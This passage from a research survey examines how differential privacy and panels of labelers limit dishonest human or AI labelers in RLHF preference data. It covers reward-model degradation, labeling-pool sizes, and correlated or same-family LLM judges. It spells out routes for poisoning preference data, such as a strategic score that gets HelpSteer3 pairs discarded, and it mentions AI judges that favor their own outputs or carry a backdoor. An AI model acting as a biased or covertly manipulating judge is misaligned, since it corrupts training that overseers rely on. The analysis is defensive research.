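
Jiang and colleagues also report the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. For Qwen at ε = 1, it was 0.39 with ordinary DPO, 0.32 with PrivDPO and 0.11 with uncorrected flips. Smoothing is supposed to reduce margins, so the much larger drop here than in accuracy does not necessarily mean a larger loss in quality.

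### Is accuracy a good measure of the damage?

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how random label flips affect accuracy and reward margins. The study trained reward models based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B on HH-RLHF with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels flipped, without correcting for the flips.

Flipping labels barely reduced accuracy at first. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels flipped and was still above 61% with 30% flipped. The reward margin fell much faster. By Wu's fitted curves, it halved at 16.3% flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Randomized response flips 26.9% of labels at ε = 1, more than enough to halve DeBERTa's margin but not Gemma's, and 37.8% at ε = 0.5, more than enough to halve both.

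A smaller margin isn't necessarily harmful. Random flips at rate q multiply the ideal predicted probability's distance from 50% by 1 − 2q. Small margins should therefore halve at about 25% flips, and large ones at a lower rate, even if the model learns the noisy labels perfectly. If every margin halves, a trainer can get exactly the same policy as without flips by halving β. A noise-corrected loss would also undo the shrinkage on average.

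But a developer who checks only accuracy could miss a substantial change in which responses the reward model scores higher. At 10% flips, the DeBERTa models disagreed with the clean models on 11.3% of test pairs. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of pairs must have changed from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Some of these reversals would also occur between two models trained on clean labels with different random seeds.

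Wu tested whether the flips changed which responses the reward models selected. For every corruption level, a version of each DeBERTa and Gemma reward model selected the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt.

This test depends only on how a reward model ranks the responses, so shrinking the margins uniformly cannot affect it. A reward model trained on clean labels scored the choices. The benefit of choosing shrank as the share of flipped labels grew, and at 50% the choices were no better than random. The corrupted models still gave their own choices higher scores as the number of responses grew.

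Flipping labels also made the models rely more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. A trainer who flips labels to limit dishonest labelers' influence may therefore end up with a policy that writes longer answers, which was the goal of some of the attacks described earlier.

The damage depended strongly on which labels changed. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins almost destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Dishonest votes on close pairs are also the hardest to recognize. Comparing actual answers shows how much a safeguard reduces alignment quality better than accuracy or margins do.

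### Adding noise only to the reward model

*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* applies private training only to the reward model. The trainer freezes a pretrained model, uses DP-SGD to train a linear reward on its features, and derives the policy from that reward without using the labels again. When there are few possible responses, the trainer can compute the best KL-regularized policy exactly. For a language model, the method samples N responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward.

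Here ε covers one whole record. The language-model experiment used Gemma-2B-IT and 32,000 training pairs from HH-RLHF, with δ = 0.00001.

| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward model | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| Private DPO | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Private reward model and private policy training | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

The rows are not directly comparable. The first gives the share of test pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. The other two give the share in which the policy assigns a higher total probability to the preferred response, a measure that tends to favor shorter responses. The experiment also has no version without noise, so it doesn't measure how much the guarantee reduces quality. Increasing ε fourfold raised the reward model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, which suggests that the frozen features limited accuracy more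 than the noise did.

A simulation with seven features gives a fairer comparison, because the true rewards were known. The best possible policy would score 0 and the untrained reference policy 1. With 1,000 comparisons, ε = 1 and a strong KL penalty, the policy derived from the private reward model scored 0.43. Training both a reward model and a policy privately gave 1.06, and private DPO gave 4.80, far worse than no training. With a weak KL penalty and only 100 comparisons, private DPO came closer to the best policy than the derived policy did, because a weak penalty amplifies errors in the reward.

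The guarantee disappears quickly as a labeler's number of records grows. Under the group privacy rule, the δ term exceeds 100% once the labeler has 23 records at ε = 0.5, or seven at ε = 2.

However, choosing among N samples does set a separate limit. A response can be chosen only if the reference model produces it, so its probability is at most N times its probability under the reference model. With N = 32, a one-in-a-million response stays below 32 in a million even if every labeler is dishonest, provided that none influenced the reference model. But each answer then requires 32 samples. In one of the paper's examples, a request for someone's phone number, the method returned an invented number when it chose from two or four samples and a refusal when it chose from eight or more.

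### Three kinds of noise on survey answers

Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, compared three mechanisms on the World Values Survey, an international survey of values and beliefs. They took 94 questions, had a language model write 20 versions of each, and trained models to predict a typical answer.

Each mechanism adds noise at a different stage, so the same ε has a different meaning:

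- Randomized response changes the combined answer that the model trains on, usually the median. Its ε covers one training label.
- The exponential mechanism draws the combined answer at random, with the probability of each option proportional to exp(ε × number of supporters/2). Its ε covers one respondent's answer to one question.
- DP-SGD adds noise to the training steps, and its ε covers one training record.

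The exponential mechanism could also suit panels of judges. If 20 judges split 12–8 over which response is better, it picks the majority's choice 88% of the time at ε = 1, and more often when the majority is larger. Randomized response at the same ε would keep the majority verdict only 73% of the time, however large the majority.

The next table shows the lowest prediction error that each mechanism reached with Qwen3.5-9B, on a scale where 0 is perfect.

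| Mechanism | ε at the lowest error | Error | Change from training without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0917 | – |
| Randomized response | 16 | 0.0891 | 3% lower |
| Exponential mechanism | 32 | 0.1289 | 41% higher |
| DP-SGD | 513 | 0.1453 | 58% higher |

The result for randomized response is less impressive than it looks, because the 1,500 training labels almost certainly stayed the same. With four possible answers, randomized response changes fewer than one label in a million at ε = 16. Qi and colleagues attribute part of the exponential mechanism's error to its tendency to select the most common answer. Even without noise, the most common answer predicted worse than the median.

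A second experiment tested smaller values of ε. The researchers trained a model to match how people in different countries answered opinion questions. Its similarity to the human answers was 0.686 before training and 0.843 after training without noise. Training with randomized response raised it to 0.748 at ε = 1, which is 39% of the gain achieved without noise, and to 0.836 at ε = 5, which is 96% of that gain.

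None of these settings would tightly limit a respondent who answers many questions. For someone who answers 50, the exponent is 50ε under the exponential mechanism. With randomized response, the limit is weaker still if the trainer randomizes each of a question's 20 versions separately. The versions share the same answer, so the ε for that answer is 20 times the stated value.

### Comparing the measured costs

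The table below lists the main results. "No guarantee" means that the δ term alone exceeds 100% for someone with 50 labels. The quality figures come from different tasks, so only rows with the same measure can be compared directly.

| Method | What ε covers | ε | ε for a labeler with 50 labels | Measured quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP-RLHF | All of one labeler's labels | 3 | 3 | Won 39% against the model before preference training |
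| AUP-RLHF | All of one labeler's labels | 8 | 8 | Won 63% against the model before preference training |
| PrivDPO | One label | 0.5 | 25 | Won 40–50% against ordinary DPO; accuracy 5.1–5.6 points lower |
| PrivDPO | One label | 1 | 50 | Accuracy 1.2–2.7 points lower than ordinary DPO |
| Uncorrected flips, similar to heavy smoothing | One label | 1 | 50 | Accuracy 3.5–4.5 points lower than ordinary DPO |
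| DP-SGD applied to DPO | One whole record | 16 | No guarantee | Accuracy 55%, compared with 64% for ordinary DPO |
| Private reward model | One whole record | 0.5–2 | No guarantee | Accuracy 58.9–59.7%, with no noise-free version for comparison |
| Randomized response on opinion questions | One training label | 1 | 50 | 39% of the gain from training without noise |
| Exponential mechanism on survey answers | One respondent's answer to one question | 32 | 1,600 | Error 41% higher than without noise |
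| DP-SGD on survey answers | One training record | 513 | No guarantee | Error 58% higher than without noise |

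## Real labeling pools: how many labelers there are and how independent they are

Documented pools of human labelers range from about 40 people to more than 6,400, while some widely used datasets have a single AI labeler. The sacrifice required to limit one labeler's influence depends on the size of the pool and how evenly its members share the work. When the labelers are AI models, it also depends on whether they are actually separate labelers.

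### How many people label, and how much each one does

According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and the reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts. If the contractors shared the work equally, each ranked the responses to about 825 prompts, or 2.5% of the total. Each ranking covered four to nine responses, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. Counting each comparison as a separate label would give each contractor at least 4,950 labels.

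Anthropic's HH-RLHF data came from a more uneven pool. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected about 162,000 comparisons. When they vetted their crowdworkers, roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data. If that held for the whole dataset, those 20 averaged about 6,480 labels each, or 4% of the total. This is a rough estimate because the workforce changed during the project. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports a similar imbalance: about 50 of the 324 crowdworkers who tried to provoke harmful answers produced about 80% of the attacks. A guarantee for every labeler has to cover the busiest one, so the average number of labels per person can understate how much noise the guarantee requires.

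*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) avoided this concentration by asking each of 1,500 participants for six conversations with chatbots. Participants scored up to four responses to their opening message and two responses to each later one. Those scores convert to at most about 67,000 comparisons, or 45 per person. Every rating carries a pseudonymous annotator ID. Per-labeler guarantees depend on such IDs, and Kirk and colleagues list their absence among the gaps in existing datasets.

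The largest of these pools had more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, who judged 40,476 pairs of responses for NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The researchers kept three scores per pair, an average of about 19 per annotator.

One vendor, Scale AI, managed the annotators for 80% of the pairs. Its annotators tended to give firm verdicts, while those at the other vendor, Translated, hedged more often. The researchers suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to judge firmly, or that Translated's prompts were easier. If a vendor's instructions can shift thousands of verdicts at once, capping each annotator's influence does not limit the vendor's influence.

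Much less is public about commercial models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists who supplies the labels as an open question and describes industrial RLHF work as closed.

### What a dishonest labeler could get past

Few of these projects resemble judge rotation. In HH-RLHF and PRISM, the labelers wrote their own prompts. A labeler who wanted to change how a model talks about one company could mention it in every conversation and then judge the answers. A PRISM participant with 0.07% of the labels could still be the only person to mention that company. InstructGPT's contractors also wrote some of the prompts, and OpenAI asked them to skip unclear ones. Label DP does not limit which prompts labelers write or skip.

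Quality control might not catch such a person either. Bai and colleagues vetted their busiest workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, so a dishonest labeler who wrote well could have passed. *Safe RLHF* (2023) describes stricter checks. The project kept 70 of about 200 candidates, and researchers reviewed at least 10% of each batch of labels and accepted the batch only if agreement reached 90%. But an annotator who reversed 5% of verdicts, all on one topic, and otherwise matched the researchers would usually pass.

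HelpSteer3's rules for combining scores also let a dishonest annotator remove pairs from the training data. Three to five people score each pair from −3 to 3, with no zero. The researchers keep the three scores that agree most, discard the pair if those three differ by more than two points, and leave ties out of reward-model training. If only three people judge a pair, a dishonest one cannot reverse the verdict of two who agree, but can erase it. When the other two both give +2, a score of −1 makes the gap three points, so the pair is discarded. When they both give +1, a score of −1 brings the rounded average to zero, which is a tie. An annotator can also mark both responses as invalid, which removes the pair no matter how many others judged it. An annotator could bias the data by removing pairs in which a rival company does well, and label DP doesn't limit this either.

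These filters also help explain HelpSteer3's high agreement, a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement is lower in data without such filters. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, cite rates of 66% for AlpacaFarm and 63% for MT-Bench, two projects that compared human verdicts on chatbot answers. Bai and colleagues found 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers.

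Panels of three reduce a dishonest labeler's influence only if labelers agree more than two-thirds of the time, and these agreement rates fall on both sides of that threshold. In a pool of 20, a dishonest labeler would decide about 4.1% of items at InstructGPT's agreement rate and about 5.6% at a rate of 63%, compared with 5% without panels.

Training data often has only one labeler's verdict per pair. The experiments in *ResponseRank* (2025) use MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts and two crowdworkers, drawn from a pool of 227 people, judged each pair of responses. To imitate typical RLHF data, the researchers picked one of the four verdicts at random and ignored the rest.

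Feng and colleagues showed people the same two answers in both orders and found inconsistent verdicts on up to 33% of pairs in complex tasks. Asking people the same question twice would therefore not reliably expose dishonesty, because a labeler who deliberately reversed a few difficult verdicts would look much like an honest one.

One experiment suggests that ordinary differences in taste have a modest effect. OpenAI divided InstructGPT's labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of the group they had not seen with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had learned from. But these accuracies are averages over all kinds of prompts, so a labeler who was dishonest about only one topic would barely change them.

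### When one AI model supplies every label

*UltraFeedback* (2023) introduced one of the best-known preference datasets labeled by AI. GPT-4 rated all 255,864 responses to its 63,967 instructions, according to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025). Because GPT-4 is the only labeler, a strict cap on each labeler's influence would restrict the influence of every label in the dataset, leaving too little signal for useful training.

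Developers still build datasets this way. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses one large model to score responses for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. Its stated aims are to lower costs and allow controlled comparisons between ways of selecting responses, not to replace human preferences entirely.

Mixing datasets dilutes a single AI labeler less than one might expect from the number of sources. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes the RLHFlow training mix, which combines eight datasets and about 796,000 comparisons. GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback, which supplies 340,025 of the comparisons, and two smaller datasets, for a total share of about 45%. If the topics are evenly mixed, a labeler with 45% of the votes can overturn a majority of up to about 91% of the other votes.

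Wang, Zeng and colleagues note that GPT-4 also tends to favor its own responses and those of models trained to respond similarly. They add that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data in 2025, despite having the strongest models.

### How many independent votes a panel contains

A developer who wants more than one AI labeler can use several models as judges, but they may make the same mistakes. Suppose k judges make errors with variance v, and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is then

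v · [1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k

The average of n independent judges has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, five judges are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent judges. Adding more judges cannot raise this equivalent number above 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% expected from independent judges with the same individual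 error rates.

The result was similar for 1,000 preference pairs, where the correlation was 0.44 and the effective number was 1.99. The majority vote was right on 92.7% of the pairs, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge. Judges from different companies were still correlated. On the sentence questions, the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60.

Kohli measured ordinary errors and included no judge trying to manipulate the result, so an effective number of two does not mean that a dishonest judge has half the influence. If nine judges rotate evenly, each still supplies one-ninth of the labels.

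Shared errors can make a panel of three more resistant to one dishonest judge, because the two honest judges disagree less often. If each honest judge is right 73% of the time, two of them disagree on 39% of items when their errors are independent but on only 22% when the correlation is 0.44. One dishonest judge in a pool of 20 would then decide 5.9% of items in the independent case and 3.3% in the correlated case. The greater danger is a bias that most of the judges share, because a majority vote cannot remove it.

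### Copies of the same judge

Running one model several times adds almost no independent votes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) sampled repeated verdicts from single models and took majority votes. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately difficult comparisons, the correlation between repeated votes was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models. At those correlations, even an unlimited number of votes would be equivalent to at most 1.06 independent ones. For the smallest Qwen3 model, going from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

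The correlation was lower for MiniMax models, at 0.664 to 0.706, so repeated votes from one model could be worth up to 1.5 independent votes. But repetition only averages out the randomness in how a model writes its verdicts. It doesn't remove a hidden aim, so a model's repeated votes still count as one labeler.

The same caution applies to different judges built on one base model. The judge pool in Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, includes Llama 3.1 8B and Selene Mini, which is based on it. Further training may have made their verdicts quite different, but a bias or backdoor in the original weights could survive in both. A trainer who cannot rule this out should count the two judges as one labeler.

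Zhu, Xie and Rao aim to avoid paying for judges that add no information by testing whether each extra judge improves predictions of known labels, given the judges already chosen. A second judge from the same model family, with a different prompt, can fail this test. On one set of chatbot comparisons, the method kept only one of seven judges. Dropping the other six saves money when all the judges are honest, but in training it would leave one labeler supplying every label.

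### Rotating judges who score differently

Judges also differ in how generous they are. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, split the variance of a benchmark score into four parts, which come from the choice of questions, randomness in the responses, differences between judges, and remaining noise. If K judges are drawn from a pool of K_tot, and σ² is the variance of the judges' average offsets from the pool's mean, the judges contribute

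(σ²/K) · (K_tot − K)/(K_tot − 1)

Asking more questions reduces the other parts but not this one. It falls only when more judges take part, and it reaches zero when every judge in the pool does.

Five models answered the 80 questions in MT-Bench and judged all the answers. With one judge and one response per question, differences between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance. Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own answers an average of 8.02 out of 10, tied for the highest average it gave any model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave Qwen's answers an average of 5.99, the lowest it gave any model.

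CyclicJudge assigns judges in strict rotation, so each scores equally often and their average offsets cancel. With five judgments per question, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of trials with a single judge, 33% with randomly drawn judges and 20% with rotation, which used the same number of judge calls.

Rotation reproduces the panel's average cheaply, but a dishonest judge can change that average. If one of five judges gave a model 1 instead of 9, the average would fall by 1.6 points, and rotation would reproduce the lower figure. That is a large drop, since leading models are often less than half a point apart.

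A judge's general leniency matters less for preference labels, because when one judge compares two responses, the leniency applies to both. It therefore cancels without any rotation, but a judge's preference for one kind of response does not.

### Preference for models of the same family

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026) measured such a preference among Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models. Judges from all four families compared responses to 194 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders, for 9,312 judgments. The responses from a judge's own family came from a different model, so no judge evaluated its own.

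Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favor their own model family by comparing how different judges treated the same family's responses. Every family received more support from its own judges than from others, by 3.4 percentage points for Llama, 7.6 for both Qwen and Yi, and 8.4 for Gemma. Checking only whether judges prefer their own family's answers can mislead, because some families write better answers. That method made Qwen judges look strongly biased and Yi judges almost neutral.

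Judges may favor familiar text. Responses from a judge's own model family were about twice as predictable to it, per token, as responses from other families. Controlling for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although this doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference.

The choice of judges often changed the winner. When one judge on the panel belonged to the same family as one of the candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a family-balanced panel. Response order also caused some of the disagreement in the study. In 55.4% of cases, judges named a different winner after the two responses swapped places. A trainer can cancel that bias by asking for judgments in both orders, but then loses any real preference on the pairs where the verdict changes.

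### Does a second judge catch a bad one?

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested whether agreement between judges from different companies makes a conclusion more trustworthy. They preregistered their hypotheses and had five models judge 4,000 chatbot comparisons that already had a human vote. The correlation between each judge's ranking of nine chatbots and the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89.

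Two of the judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, each matched the human conclusion on 22 of 23 pairs of chatbots. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and matched the human one on only seven. Requiring Luna and either of the other two to agree removed most of Luna's mismatches, but only eight of the 23 pairs then had a conclusion.

Luna's preferences differed from those of the human voters, but this was not deception. Still, the result suggests that if a trainer kept only the labels on which two judges agree, a dishonest judge could block most of an honest judge's verdicts but not reverse them, much like an annotator who erases pairs in HelpSteer3.

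In comparisons where all three judges picked a winner, all three also disagreed with the human vote 15.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% if their disagreements had been independent. Han and Kim caution that each comparison had only one human vote. An unusual vote would make all the judges look wrong, so the figure does not prove that they share a bias.

### What a per-label guarantee means in three human pools

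Under group privacy, a guarantee of ε = 1 per label does little to limit real labelers. Even the average HelpSteer3 annotator, with 19 scores, could multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e¹⁹, or about 180 million. The table gives this factor for three other pools. For InstructGPT and PRISM, it assumes that labels are split equally among the labelers, and it counts each InstructGPT ranking as one label. The last column treats every label as a binary verdict and shows how many labels randomized response would have to flip to reduce one labeler's factor to 20.

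| Pool | Labels per labeler (m) | Share of all labels | Factor e^m at ε = 1 per label | Flips needed for a factor of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, one of the 20 busiest workers | about 6,480 | 4% | about 10²⁸¹⁴ | 49.99% |
| InstructGPT | about 825 | 2.5% | about 10³⁵⁸ | 49.9% |
| PRISM | about 45 | 0.07% | about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 48.3% |
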